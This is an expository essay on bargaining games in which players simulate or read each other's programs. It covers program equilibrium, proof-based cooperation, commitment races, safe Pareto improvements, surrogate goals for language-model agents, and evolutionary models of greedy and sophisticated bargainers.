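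In an example from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, as in the ten-dollar game, a player loses by being known to see the other's choice. Two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns 6 if neither sees the other's choice. If the follower is known to see the leader's choice, the leader produces more and earns 7, while the follower earns 2. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer then let the follower see the choice with probability $p$, which the leader knows. In equilibria without randomising, the leader chooses the lower output when $p$ is at most 2/3 and the higher output when $p$ is at least 3/4. With the higher output, the follower earns 2 whether or not it sees the leader's choice, so its loss comes from the leader's belief about $p$.

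### When people may look for free

*Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2006) reports an experiment in which the responder sets a minimum acceptable offer while the proposer freely chooses whether to learn it before making an offer. In theory, the proposer should learn the minimum and offer exactly that, and a responder who expects this should demand most of the money.

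More proposers looked as the experiment went on, and more of those who looked used the information to earn as much as they could. But a substantial share chose not to look at all, even though the information was free. Most of those who did look refused to offer more than half, so they best-responded only to responders who would accept half or less. Both behaviors broke the model's rules, but they protected proposers, so the option to look reduced their earnings only a little.

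*Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen, 2007) finds, in an evolutionary model, that responders get a larger share when proposers are more likely to receive correct information about the minimum offer responders will accept, and when that information costs less.

### Learning the odds but not the outcome

A simulator that reads a program may be unable to predict the program's random numbers. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore changes what the simulator learns. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to learn the probability of each of the robot's actions, but not which action it will choose this time. In rock-paper-scissors, she learns nothing useful by simulating a robot that picks each option a third of the time. If Bob instead picks at random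 from three robots, each of which always plays a different option, she can simulate the one he picked and learn exactly what it will play.

The change eliminates cooperation in the simple trust game. In the sequel's version, trust earns each side $20,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 to Bob if it defects. If Bob's robot always cooperates, he can swap it for one that defects 1 per cent of the time, since Alice will still trust it after reading its probabilities. He can keep raising the defection rate until the robot cooperates only 5/6 of the time, when trusting it earns her nothing on average. She then can't recover the $2,000 that simulation costs, so she never simulates and walks out, as she would have without the option to simulate.

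Cooperation returns if Alice can also trust the robot partially, which earns each player $10,000 if it cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it defects. She would now switch from full to partial trust if the robot cooperated less than about 88 per cent of the time, and the switch would cost Bob money. He therefore doesn't lower the robot's rate of cooperation below that level, at which full trust still earns Alice nearly $6,000 on average, enough to pay for the simulation.

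The ten-dollar game has no such check on the human. Suppose the simulator is certain to simulate and the human can commit to any mixture of 1, 5 and 9. The human never gets more than the number they write, so no mixture can average more than $9. Always writing 9 achieves this, because the simulator's best response is 1. Writing 9 with probability 4/5 and 5 otherwise would leave the simulator indifferent between 1 and 5, and even if it chose 1, the human would average only $8.20.

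Bob gains from randomising because a small chance of defection takes money from Alice without changing her response. The human who writes 9 has no similar gain available, because that demand already takes everything except the last dollar. Bob also has a reason to cheat after the simulation. If Alice trusts a robot that she has seen cooperate, Bob would like to swap it for one that defects. The human has no such reason, because 9 is still the best choice once the simulator has seen it and written 1.

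When the simulator has to pay for this weaker kind of simulation, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, including the wasteful ones. In these equilibria the simulator already knows the human's odds, so it has no reason to pay to learn them. The equilibrium in which the human writes 9 with probability $c$ also remains, but the human has to randomise before submitting a program, by choosing between one that always writes 9 and one that always writes 5. If a single program did the randomising, the simulator would learn only that a 9 was unlikely, and it would write 5, as it would have done without simulating.

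### Simulating a player who sees the simulator's move

Kovařík and colleagues generalise the failure in the trust game to cases where the simulated player is perfectly informed. The simulator moves first, and the other player sees the move and responds. Before moving, the simulator can pay to learn the other player's rule for responding, including any probabilities in it. The other player does not have to choose its own best response, but it cannot choose a response if a different one would be better for both players. They prove that, under these conditions, simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game.

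The proof relies on the simulated player using a rule that responds differently to each of the simulator's moves. The simulated player can respond to every move but one as harshly as the restriction allows, which makes the remaining move more attractive by comparison. It can then reduce what the simulator gets from that move until the simulator earns only what it could have guaranteed itself anyway, and so has no reason to pay for a simulation.

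In the ten-dollar game, this order of moves favours the simulator. The simulator writes 9, and the human sees it. Replying with 5 or 9 would give both players nothing, while replying with 1 would give both something, so the restriction forces the human to write 1. The simulator gets 9 dollars without simulating anyone. Without the restriction, the human could submit a program that writes 9 if the simulator writes 1 and otherwise leaves both players with nothing. A simulator that had read this program would write 1.

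### Simulators that refuse and opponents that don't adjust

The human's demand of 9 succeeds in these models because the simulator always best-responds to what it sees, an assumption that Kovařík and colleagues say limits their results. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies simulators that instead test an agent, perhaps several times, and deploy it only if it behaves as intended in every test. In one example, the agent values its preferred action at 10 and the intended one at 1, and gets nothing if it fails a test. A bargainer that worked this way would refuse to deal after seeing a demand of 9, as a simulator with the firm policy does.

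Other recent work on negotiation concerns opponents who follow a rule that they didn't choose with the simulator in mind. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024), two players repeat the demand game, and one models how the other's demands change from round to round. One way of building the model starts with 30 preliminary rounds of observation. The modelling player then chooses demands to maximise its total earnings, and its success depends heavily on how accurately it predicts the other's demands.

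*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) considers repeated negotiations, including one between a buyer and a seller. One of its proofs uses an opponent who accepts any proposal that leaves it no worse off if the proposal comes with a particular message, and otherwise ends the game. A seller who could simulate such a buyer would find the right message and ask for the buyer's entire budget. The seller would keep the whole gain from the trade, because this buyer follows the same rule even when the seller can work it out.

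## Two players who can read each other's programs

Suppose both players in the ten-dollar game, A and B, are simulators that follow the yielding policy. A runs B's procedure, which starts by running A's, so neither player ever arrives at a demand.

In some games, two players can't both predict each other, whatever method they use. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which two girls jump and each lands on one foot. One girl tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Each robot can see the other's program. If both could predict each other in time, their feet would have to both match and not match, so at least one robot must fail to predict the other in time.

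The ten-dollar game has the opposite problem. If A writes 7 and B writes 3, each has predicted the other correctly and taken what was left, and the same is true of all eleven pairs that add up to ten. Glass (2026) describes a similar problem in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* with the rule "share if and only if the other player would share with me". If both players follow it, the rule is satisfied whether they both share or both refuse, and working through the regress step by step never settles which will happen.

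### Stopping at random

A program can escape the regress by sometimes acting without simulating. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes such a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, each nested simulation has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it contains 99 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

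A yielding simulator can use the same method. With probability $\varepsilon$ it writes a starting number that its designer chose, and otherwise it runs the opponent and yields. When $\varepsilon$ is small, A's chain of simulations ends in A's program about half the time and in B's the other half. A writes its own starting number in the first case and whatever B's starting number leaves in the second. The same holds for B, whose chain is separate from A's.

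| A's starting number | B's starting number | Demands clash | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Never | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 7 | 3 | Never | $7.00 | $3.00 |
| 9 | 5 | 25% | $4.75 | $1.75 |
| 9 | 9 | 25% | $2.75 | $2.75 |

The programs now finish, but the split depends on the starting numbers, which the designers had to pick without simulating anything. If B starts from 5, A does best by also starting from 5. If B starts from 9, A averages $2.75 by starting from 9 and only $1 by starting from 1.

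A designer can also exploit a yielding simulator by submitting a program that always writes 9. This program earns $9 whenever the simulator simulates it, or $8.91 on average if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the simulator writes 5 when it doesn't simulate. To prevent this, the simulator can write 5 if the simulated opponent writes 5 or less, and 10 otherwise, so that a program that always writes 9 earns nothing.

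With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that each simulation then starts $2-2\varepsilon$ new ones on average, so the simulations can multiply forever. In their solution, a program first draws the total depth at random and then gives each program it simulates a smaller depth.

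### Searching for a proof

Programs can also reason about each other without running each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that looks for a proof, at most $k$ symbols long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In the ten-dollar game, the equivalent program looks for a proof that the opponent will write 5 or less against it. It writes 5 if it finds one and 10 otherwise.

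Two copies of this program cooperate once $k$ is large enough, although it seems that they should fail because each needs a proof about the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument. The copies cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of $p$, then $p$ is true" for some statement $p$, it can also prove $p$. Critch proves a version for proofs of limited length, which applies to the ten-dollar program as follows.

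1. Let $p$ be the statement that the program writes 5 or less against a copy of itself.
2. If a proof of $p$ within the length limit exists, the program finds it and writes 5, which makes $p$ true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 from the program's code.
4. By the bounded theorem, $p$ is therefore true whenever $k$ is large enough. The program writes 5 or less only after finding a proof, so both copies must have found one, and both write 5.

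Critch's result covers any two programs, not just copies, as long as each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates and their search limits are large enough. It also applies to an uneven split if "cooperate" means writing 7 for one player and 3 for the other.

But both programs must be looking for the same split. Suppose A writes 7 if it can prove that B will write 3 or less, and B writes 5 if it can prove that A will write 5 or less. Otherwise, each writes 10. A never writes 5 or less, so B finds no proof and writes 10. A then finds no proof either, and both get nothing. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem because cooperative programs have only one agreement to look for.

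Finding proofs about real programs is difficult. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but one can always run it. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The programs that tried to analyse their opponents did so badly that the top three finishers all ignored the code and played at random.

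Glass instead used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6. Players wrote their strategies in English, and the model read both texts and decided whether one player would share a sum equally or take it all. It decided that the strategy "share if and only if the other player would share with me" would share with itself, so it picked one of the two consistent outcomes without a proof or a random stop. Because sharing always meant an equal split, the tournament didn't test how such players would decide who gets more.

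### Program equilibrium

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced a more general model that includes these programs. Each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program can read the other's text before producing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's programs avoid the regress by comparing their texts instead of working out what the other program will do. For the ten-dollar game, both players could submit the following program.

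1. If the other program's text differs from this one, write 10.
2. If the texts are the same and this is player A's program, write 7.
3. If the texts are the same and this is player B's program, write 3.

If both players submit this program, A gets 7 dollars and B gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program demands all 10 dollars and B gets nothing, so B has no reason to change. The same is true of A.

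Tennenholtz proves that this method can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what the other could hold them down to. In the ten-dollar game, either player can hold the other to zero by writing 10, so the second condition rules out no payoffs. All 66 pairs of whole-dollar payoffs that add to ten or less are possible, including wasteful ones such as 2 dollars each. Replacing the 7 and 3 in the program with 5 and 5, or with 1 and 9, gives another equilibrium.

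The eleven exact splits were already equilibria when the players wrote numbers. Programs add a response to a player who departs from the agreed split. A human could write 9 against the yielding simulator and collect 9 dollars, but a player who submits "write 9" against the program above gets nothing, and can see this by reading the program. The firm policy also refuses a 9, but it earns nothing from humans who don't know about it. When both programs are readable, being predicted is no longer an advantage in itself. But mutual reading is compatible with both 5–5 and 9–1, so it doesn't determine who gets more.

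Comparing texts is also fragile. Critch points out that adding a comment to one program, or writing it in a different programming language, makes the comparison fail. In the ten-dollar game, both players would then write 10, even if their programs were meant to carry out the same split. Proof search and random stopping avoid this because they depend on what the opponent's program does. Cooper and colleagues show that, if the programs also share a source of random numbers, simulation can sustain any feasible payoffs that are strictly better for each player than being punished. The shared source also makes new agreements possible, such as tossing a common coin to choose between 6–4 and 7–3, which gives A $6.50 on average. With separate coins, the programs' demands would clash a quarter of the time.

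Critch concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for programs like these, because the opponent reads a program's code before the program produces its output, so the output comes too late to cause the benefit. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues the opposite, that a causal reasoner has reason enough to submit a conditional program because doing so will cause the opponent to read it and respond. Critch is considering the program's output, while the essay is about the designer's choice of program.

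### Commitment races

Each program can respond to the other, but the designers must choose without seeing each other's choice. Suppose each designer can submit either "write 9" or a yielding program, and that two yielding programs settle on 5 each. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B submits "write 9" | B submits the yielding program |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits "write 9"** | $0, $0 | $9, $1 |
| **A submits the yielding program** | $1, $9 | $5, $5 |

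These payoffs are ranked as in Chicken. Each designer wants to submit the demand that the other program takes as given. LessWrong contributors call this contest a commitment race. If both designers reason as the human did against the perfect simulator, both submit "write 9" and get nothing.

Gibbard discusses this way of reasoning in his comments on the philosopher Edward McClennen. Standard game theory assumes that a rational player expects a rational opponent to have foreseen the player's choice. McClennen thought this assumption would justify choosing as if one were moving first, which would make both drivers in Chicken go straight and crash. He concluded that the assumption must be wrong. Gibbard agrees that choosing this way is foolish but denies that the assumption justifies it.

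His argument depends on two meanings of "if I write 9, my opponent will expect it". The first is that if I learn I am going to write 9, I should conclude that my opponent expects a 9. This is reasonable if we can both work out what is rational. The second is that if I had written 9, my opponent would have expected it, whatever is rational. This doesn't follow, because if 5 is the rational choice, my opponent expects a 5, and my writing 9 would cause a clash.

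Gibbard compares this to adding up two prizes of 58 and 67 dollars on a multiple-choice test, where a wrong answer means losing the money. Someone good at arithmetic can say, "If I'm going to answer 130, then 130 is right." But choosing 130 can't make them richer, because the sum is 125.

To put the difference in symbols, let $R(x)$ be the best reply to a demand $x$, and let $u(x,y)$ be what a player earns by writing $x$ when the other writes $y$. The standard requirement is that $x$ does at least as well against $R(x)$ as any other demand would do:

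$$u(x,R(x)) \ge u(y,R(x)) \quad\text{for every } y.$$

The rule that leads to the crash compares each demand with the best reply to that demand:

$$u(x,R(x)) \ge u(y,R(y)) \quad\text{for every } y.$$

Every demand from 0 to 9 meets the standard requirement, so that requirement doesn't select a split. If we set aside 10, as before, only 9 satisfies the other rule. That rule is sound for a human whose number a simulator will read and yield to, because changing the number would change the reply, but it isn't sound for two designers who submit their programs at the same time.

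A designer can still reasonably submit "write 9". If A thinks that B will submit the yielding program with probability $y$, then "write 9" earns $9y$ on average and yielding earns $1+4y$, so "write 9" is better whenever $y$ is above one fifth. Suppose both designers put the probability at 30 per cent. Each expects $2.70 from "write 9" and $2.20 from yielding, so both submit "write 9" and get nothing, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs beforehand. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* uses this kind of case to argue that intelligent agents can end up in conflict even when it leaves them all worse off. There is also an equilibrium in which both designers randomise and each yields a fifth of the time. Their demands then clash in 64 per cent of games, and each averages $1.80.

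"Write 9" earns nothing against programs that refuse any demand above 5. But refusal is hard to maintain. If everyone submits refusing programs, a yielding program earns 5 dollars like the rest, so designers lose nothing by switching to it. Once enough have switched, "write 9" pays again. Glass finds the same weakness in the sharing game, where players who always share earn as much as players who share only with cooperators when no exploiters are present.

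*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that updateless (UDT) agents, which choose the policy that a wiser earlier self would have committed to, make the race worse rather than avoid it. A UDT agent does well against an opponent that adapts to it, because its policy comes first in the order of reasoning. For the same reason, two UDT agents each try to settle their own policy before considering the other's, in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Policies are also more complicated to choose than single actions, and the race leaves less time to choose them.

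*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* agrees that updatelessness brings the two agents back to simultaneous Chicken. Updatelessness can prevent careless commitments, such as those made by an agent that never considered an even split. But an agent that wants to influence the bargain still has a reason not to let its demand depend on the other's. The two agents may also start with different beliefs about whom they will meet, and so choose incompatible policies even if they follow the same decision theory.

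*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* suggests that players normally learn which equilibrium they are in from repeated play, real or imagined. UDT agents that ignore what they learn give up this way of coordinating. Learning wouldn't guarantee a good result, though, because repeated games have many equilibria too.

### Can extra computing power do harm?

Some LessWrong contributors think a theory must be mistaken if it makes a rational agent regret having more computing power, because the agent can always use less of that power, just as it can ignore free information. They also argue that if both players want to come first in the order of reasoning, neither can count on doing so, and that an agent doesn't have to reward every opponent who tries to come first.

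The argument works better for readable programs than for the earlier simulator. Ann had looked at the card and couldn't prove that she would ignore what she knew, but a designer can submit "write 9", and the opponent can see that this program reads nothing. Against any fixed opposing program, a wider choice of programs can't reduce the most a designer can earn. But the opposing designer can also choose a program that reads nothing, so when both are free to ignore information, they are back at the table in which both may write 9.

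In the discussion under *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one commenter argues that an agent can't be exploited for thinking more. Suppose a smart driver makes itself reckless because it knows that a UDT agent swerves for reckless drivers. The UDT agent could deliberately crash into such drivers, which would remove the incentive to become one. Another commenter replies that the agent would have to avoid treating a proven fact about its opponent as fixed, and that nobody knows how to build such an agent in general.

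The first commenter then writes a formal version of UDT that swerves unless the opponent provably swerves. The other commenter asks whether a human should swerve against it, given that it has far more computing power and can simulate the human. The first commenter concedes that they would go straight and the agent would swerve. They argue that a human who assumes arithmetic is consistent can predict this agent better than it can predict itself.

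### Proposed remedies

Some bargains fail because one side has private information. Suppose B may have an offer of 6 dollars from someone else if this deal fails. A can't tell a real offer from a bluff, so A either risks losing the deal or gives up money unnecessarily. Conditional disclosure could help. B's program would show its records to A's program only if it could confirm from A's code that A's program would use them to split equally whatever the deal adds. If the offer is real, the deal adds 4 dollars, so B gets 8 and A gets 2. If there is no offer, they get 5 each. This requires that B can't forge the records, that A's program can't use them for anything else, and that both players accept the formula. It doesn't help two players who already know all the stakes and disagree about the split.

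A popular proposal for handling that disagreement is to demand a fair share and follow Yudkowsky's rule for refusing anything worse. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* objects that this prevents conflict only if nearly everyone adopts it or opponents adjust to it. An agent that fixes its own policy to avoid exploitation can't be confident that its opponent won't do the same.

Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for players with different ideas of fairness to reach a deal. Each player lists a series of fallback outcomes, starting with the split it thinks is fair and getting worse for both players. Suppose fractions of a dollar are allowed, and A and B each think they should get $6. For every dollar that A gives up on its list, B's share also falls by 10 cents, and B's list works the same way. The lists meet where each player gets about $3.78. This wastes about $2.44, but both players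 do better than if they got nothing. If A instead claims $7 as its fair share, it gets about $3.67, so exaggerating leaves it worse off.

A player may still refuse to join a procedure that makes conflict less harmful. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* describes an agent that expects its opponent to back down. If the agent joins the procedure, the opponent may become bolder. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

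Suppose a clash in the two-program table pays each player 50 cents instead of nothing. In the equilibrium where both designers randomise, they now yield only one time in nine, and each averages $1.44 instead of $1.80. Both earn less because the increase in clashes outweighs the higher payoff from each one.

Safe Pareto improvements, which are meant to avoid this problem, are changes to how agents act that leave no player worse off than the default, however the default would have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that can implement them. Each program contains a default program and a rule that assigns a better outcome to each default outcome. If both rules assign the same improvement, the programs play it. Otherwise, they play their defaults. In the ten-dollar game, if both defaults write 9, both players get nothing,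 so 5–5 and 7–3 are both improvements. But if A's rule assigns 7–3 and B's assigns 5–5, the programs still write 9 and the players get nothing. The players therefore have to agree on the improvement in advance. Adding the rule also must not make their default demands more aggressive.

A surrogate goal is a special case that deals with threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and lose nothing, because the cost to her and the chance of success are the same. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's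 business is unharmed. Bob doesn't have to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. But Alice has to believe that the agent really treats the two threats alike, or she will keep threatening to run the advertisements.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such an instruction in 101 scenarios. Simply asking a model to adopt the surrogate goal was much less effective than training it on examples or having it translate the new threat into the ordinary one and answer that in a separate context. The comparison measured whether the threatened agent responded the same way to both threats, but not whether someone in Alice's position would expect it to.

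## Obstinate and sophisticated players in an evolving population

The designers in a commitment race choose their programs by reasoning about each other, which can lead them both to write programs that demand 9. In an evolutionary model, players follow rules without reasoning about which to adopt, and rules that earn more become more common, for example because players copy whoever is doing well. Whether a player benefits from recognising an opponent depends on the rest of the population, which changes as the more successful rules spread.

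Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studies a population with two kinds of player. An obstinate player makes the same demand against every opponent. A sophisticated player recognises the opponent's strategy and best-responds to it, like a perfect simulator that follows the yielding policy.

### How the players earn and spread

Let the sum be 1, so that a demand of 0.9 means nine dollars out of ten. The usual rules of the demand game apply when two obstinate players meet. When a sophisticated player meets an obstinate player who demands $d$, the obstinate player gets $d$ and the sophisticated player gets $1-d$.

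Two sophisticated players would face the same regress as two yielding simulators. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, reports that Ellingsen avoids it by assuming that sophisticated players respond only to obstinate opponents. In the populations Ellingsen finds stable, every bargain ends in an equal split, including those between two sophisticated players. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, give two sophisticated players half each in their version of the model, and the examples below do the same.

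Ellingsen uses the replicator dynamics, a standard equation for how strategies spread. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $\pi_i$ is what the strategy earns on average, and $\bar\pi$ is the average across the whole population, then

$$\dot x_i = x_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi).$$

A strategy therefore becomes more common when it earns more than the average, and less common when it earns less.

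### How sophisticated players feed greed

If every obstinate player demands 0.9, the payoffs are the same as in the game where designers choose between "write 9" and the yielding program, with the sum scaled to 1. As in that game, the two strategies earn the same when 80 per cent of players are obstinate and 20 per cent are sophisticated. Everyone then earns 0.18.

This balance is self-correcting. If more than 80 per cent of players were obstinate, they would clash with each other more often and earn less than sophisticated players, so their share would fall. An obstinate player gets nine times as much as a sophisticated player when the two meet, but gets nothing when it meets another obstinate player, which offsets the advantage.

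Suppose a mutant, a rare player with a new strategy, demands 0.95. It also clashes with every obstinate player, but it collects 0.95 from each sophisticated player, so it earns 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. This is more than 0.18, so the mutant's strategy spreads and replaces the demand of 0.9.

The same thing can happen again at 0.95. Let $d$ be any obstinate demand between 0.5 and 1, and let $x$ be the share of obstinate players. On average, an obstinate player earns $d(1-x)$ and a sophisticated player earns $(1-d)x+0.5(1-x)$. These are equal when $x=2d-1$, and everyone then earns an average of $2d(1-d)$.

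| Obstinate demand | Obstinate share of population | Bargains that fail | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 81% | 0.095 |

In each of these populations, a slightly greedier mutant earns more than the residents. An early version of the paper, *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1995), describes this as "flexibility attracts greediness". Sophisticated players make greed profitable by yielding to greedy demands, and they receive less as those demands increase.

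The process ends with players who demand the whole sum. They always earn more than the sophisticated players, who get nothing from them and can earn money only from each other. The sophisticated players die out, and the remaining players earn nothing because they all demand the whole sum.

### Why the equal split survives

Suppose a few fair players, meaning obstinate players who demand exactly half, enter a population of greedy players, who demand the whole sum. The fair players get nothing from the greedy players but 0.5 from each other. The greedy players get nothing from anyone, so the fair players spread. A few sophisticated players would also get 0.5 from each other, but the greedy players would collect the whole sum from each of them and spread faster than they do.

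Fair players follow the firm policy, which earns nothing against a single human who always writes 9. In an evolving population, though, the policy also makes greedy players less common, because they earn nothing against it.

Fair players can enter only after greedy players have eliminated the sophisticated players they depend on. In the population where 80 per cent demand 0.9, a fair mutant would earn only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the residents.

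Ellingsen asks which populations are neutrally stable, so his argument doesn't depend on following a population along this path. In a neutrally stable population, no rare mutant can earn more than the residents, although it may earn the same. According to Dawid and Dermietzel's summary of his result, the neutrally stable populations are those in which more than half the players are fair and the rest are sophisticated.

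Everyone in such a population gets 0.5 from every bargain. A mutant who demands less gets less. A mutant who demands $d$ above 0.5 gets $d$ from sophisticated players and nothing from fair ones, so if $f$ is the share of fair players, the mutant gains only if

$$d(1-f) > 0.5.$$

If 30 per cent of players are fair, any demand above about 0.71 earns more than 0.5 on average, but once more than half are fair, even demanding the whole sum earns less than that.

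Sophisticated players also prevent the population from settling on an uneven split. Suppose all players are obstinate, with two thirds demanding 0.4 and one third demanding 0.6. Everyone earns 0.4, because those who demand 0.6 fail to reach a deal a third of the time. A fair mutant would earn only 0.33, so fair players can't spread. Khan credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with an earlier argument that mixed populations like this can be stable, although random shocks tend to move them towards the equal split. But a sophisticated mutant would take 0.6 from two thirds of the population and 0.4 from the rest, earning about 0.53, and would spread.

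Recognising opponents is therefore valuable when obstinate players make different demands, but once most players are fair, sophisticated and fair players earn the same, as refusing and yielding programs did. Selection then doesn't keep the proportions of sophisticated and fair players fixed, which is why Ellingsen finds only neutral stability.

### When the sum is uncertain

Ellingsen's second result is that, if the sum is uncertain enough, sophisticated players persist alongside greedy obstinate ones and some bargains fail. A small change to the earlier example shows how this can happen.

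Suppose the sum is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. Obstinate players must fix their demands in advance, while sophisticated players see the actual sum and take whatever the opponent leaves. A sophisticated player facing a demand of 0.9 gets nothing when the sum is small and 0.2 when it is large, an average of 0.1. Two sophisticated players still average 0.5 each. These averages match those when the sum was always 1, so the types again balance at 80 per cent obstinate and 20 per cent sophisticated, and everyone earns 0.18.

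But a mutant who demands 0.95 now gets a deal with a sophisticated player only when the sum is 1.1. It earns 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.095, about half of what it earned before, and can't spread. A mutant who demands the full 1.1 earns only 0.11. The risk of demanding more than the sum limits how much players demand, so sophisticated players still get something when the sum is large. A fair mutant still earns only 0.10, so it can't spread either.

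Sophisticated players can also enter a population of modest obstinate players when the sum varies. If everyone demands 0.45, which is safe for either sum, they each earn that amount. A sophisticated mutant takes 0.45 when the sum is small and 0.65 when it is large, and averages 0.55. If everyone demands 0.5 instead, they earn nothing when the sum is small and average 0.25, while the mutant averages 0.5. The mutant does better because any fixed demand is either too low when the sum is large or too high when it is small.

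The amount of uncertainty about the sum affects whether sophisticated players can invade a population of obstinate ones. Khan reports that, in Ellingsen's model, some disturbance of the sum leaves only fair players in the stable population. A little uncertainty might not be enough for an invasion, partly because adapting could have a cost. Suppose it costs 0.05 to find out the sum and the opponent's strategy. If the sum is equally likely to be 0.98 or 1.02, obstinate players can safely demand 0.49. A sophisticated mutant then averages 0.51 before the cost and 0.46 after it, which is less than the obstinate players earn. If the sum is instead 0.9 or 1.1, the mutant averages 0.50 after the cost, while the obstinate players earn 0.45.

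Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, finds that greedy behaviour also survives in a two-stage version of the demand game, where it can waste almost the whole sum. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, evolution eliminates tough responders if the proposer can't directly observe their commitment to rejecting low offers, because the proposer then can't adjust to the commitment and the responders gain nothing from it.

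### A hundred simulated bargainers

Ellingsen's stable populations can withstand a few mutants, but perhaps not a steady supply of them. Dawid and Dermietzel tested this with computer simulations of 100 players over 50,000 periods. In each period, the program paired the players at random to divide a sum of 1. Obstinate players could demand any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1, so there were eleven obstinate strategies in addition to the sophisticated one. When two demands left money unclaimed, the program divided the whole sum in proportion to the demands, so demands of 0.2 and 0.6 earned 0.25 and 0.75.

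The players started with random strategies and occasionally copied the strategy of a more successful player. When updating, they had a 1 per cent chance of picking a strategy at random instead.

Without the sophisticated strategy, nearly everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so, whichever way the players updated. With it, the equal split broke down repeatedly. In one run that Dawid and Dermietzel describe in detail, the equal split lasted until roughly the middle. Demands were then well above half for almost 10,000 periods, and many bargains failed, before the equal split returned and lasted to the end.

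The breakdown in that run had several steps.

1. Shortly before period 20,000, many fair players switched to the sophisticated strategy. Part of the switch was random drift. A brief appearance of players who demanded 0.2 also helped, because a sophisticated player took 0.8 from them while a fair player got about 0.71.
2. Bargains continued to end in equal splits, so nothing in the players' demands showed that the population had become vulnerable.
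3. Around period 23,000, mutations produced a few players who demanded the whole sum. They earned a lot from the many sophisticated players, and their strategy spread until it had displaced both the sophisticated and the fair players.
4. With nobody left to give way, almost every bargain failed.
5. Pairs of matching demands, such as 0.8 and 0.2, then appeared. These made the sophisticated strategy profitable again, which led to further greed and further breakdowns until a population of fair players emerged.

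These steps are consistent with Ellingsen's result. In his stable populations, the share of fair players ranges from just over half to all, and selection doesn't stop a population from drifting within that range. Once drift and mutation have reduced that share to less than half, a mutant who demands everything earns more than the residents.

Dawid and Dermietzel also varied how players learned. An updating player looked at $k$ randomly chosen players and copied the one with the highest average earnings. Players updated every 5 or every 50 periods on average, either all together or at separate times. The following table shows how far demands were from half, averaged over all periods and over 20 runs.

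| How players updated | $k=5$ | $k=30$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Together, every 50 periods** | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| **Together, every 5 periods** | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| **Separately, every 50 periods on average** | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| **Separately, every 5 periods on average** | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

The largest figure corresponds to demands that missed an even split by more than two dollars on average when dividing ten dollars. In those runs, players averaged 0.297 per bargain. Since a successful bargain gave the two players an average of 0.5, about 41 per cent of bargains must have failed. When players who updated on the same schedule could observe everyone, they averaged 0.46, which implies that about 8 per cent failed.

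Observing more players usually kept demands closer to half. The one exception was the increase from 5 to 30 observed players when players updated separately every 50 periods, and its effect was not statistically significant. When everyone can copy the most successful player, the population soon becomes uniform. It breaks down more often, because a couple of lucky mutants can convert everyone to the sophisticated strategy, but it recovers much faster.

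The frequency of updating had no such consistent effect. Updating every 5 periods instead of every 50 brought demands closer to half in most cases, but moved them further away when all the players updated together and could observe everyone. In that case, a strategy that had been lucky in a few bargains could take over the whole population at once.

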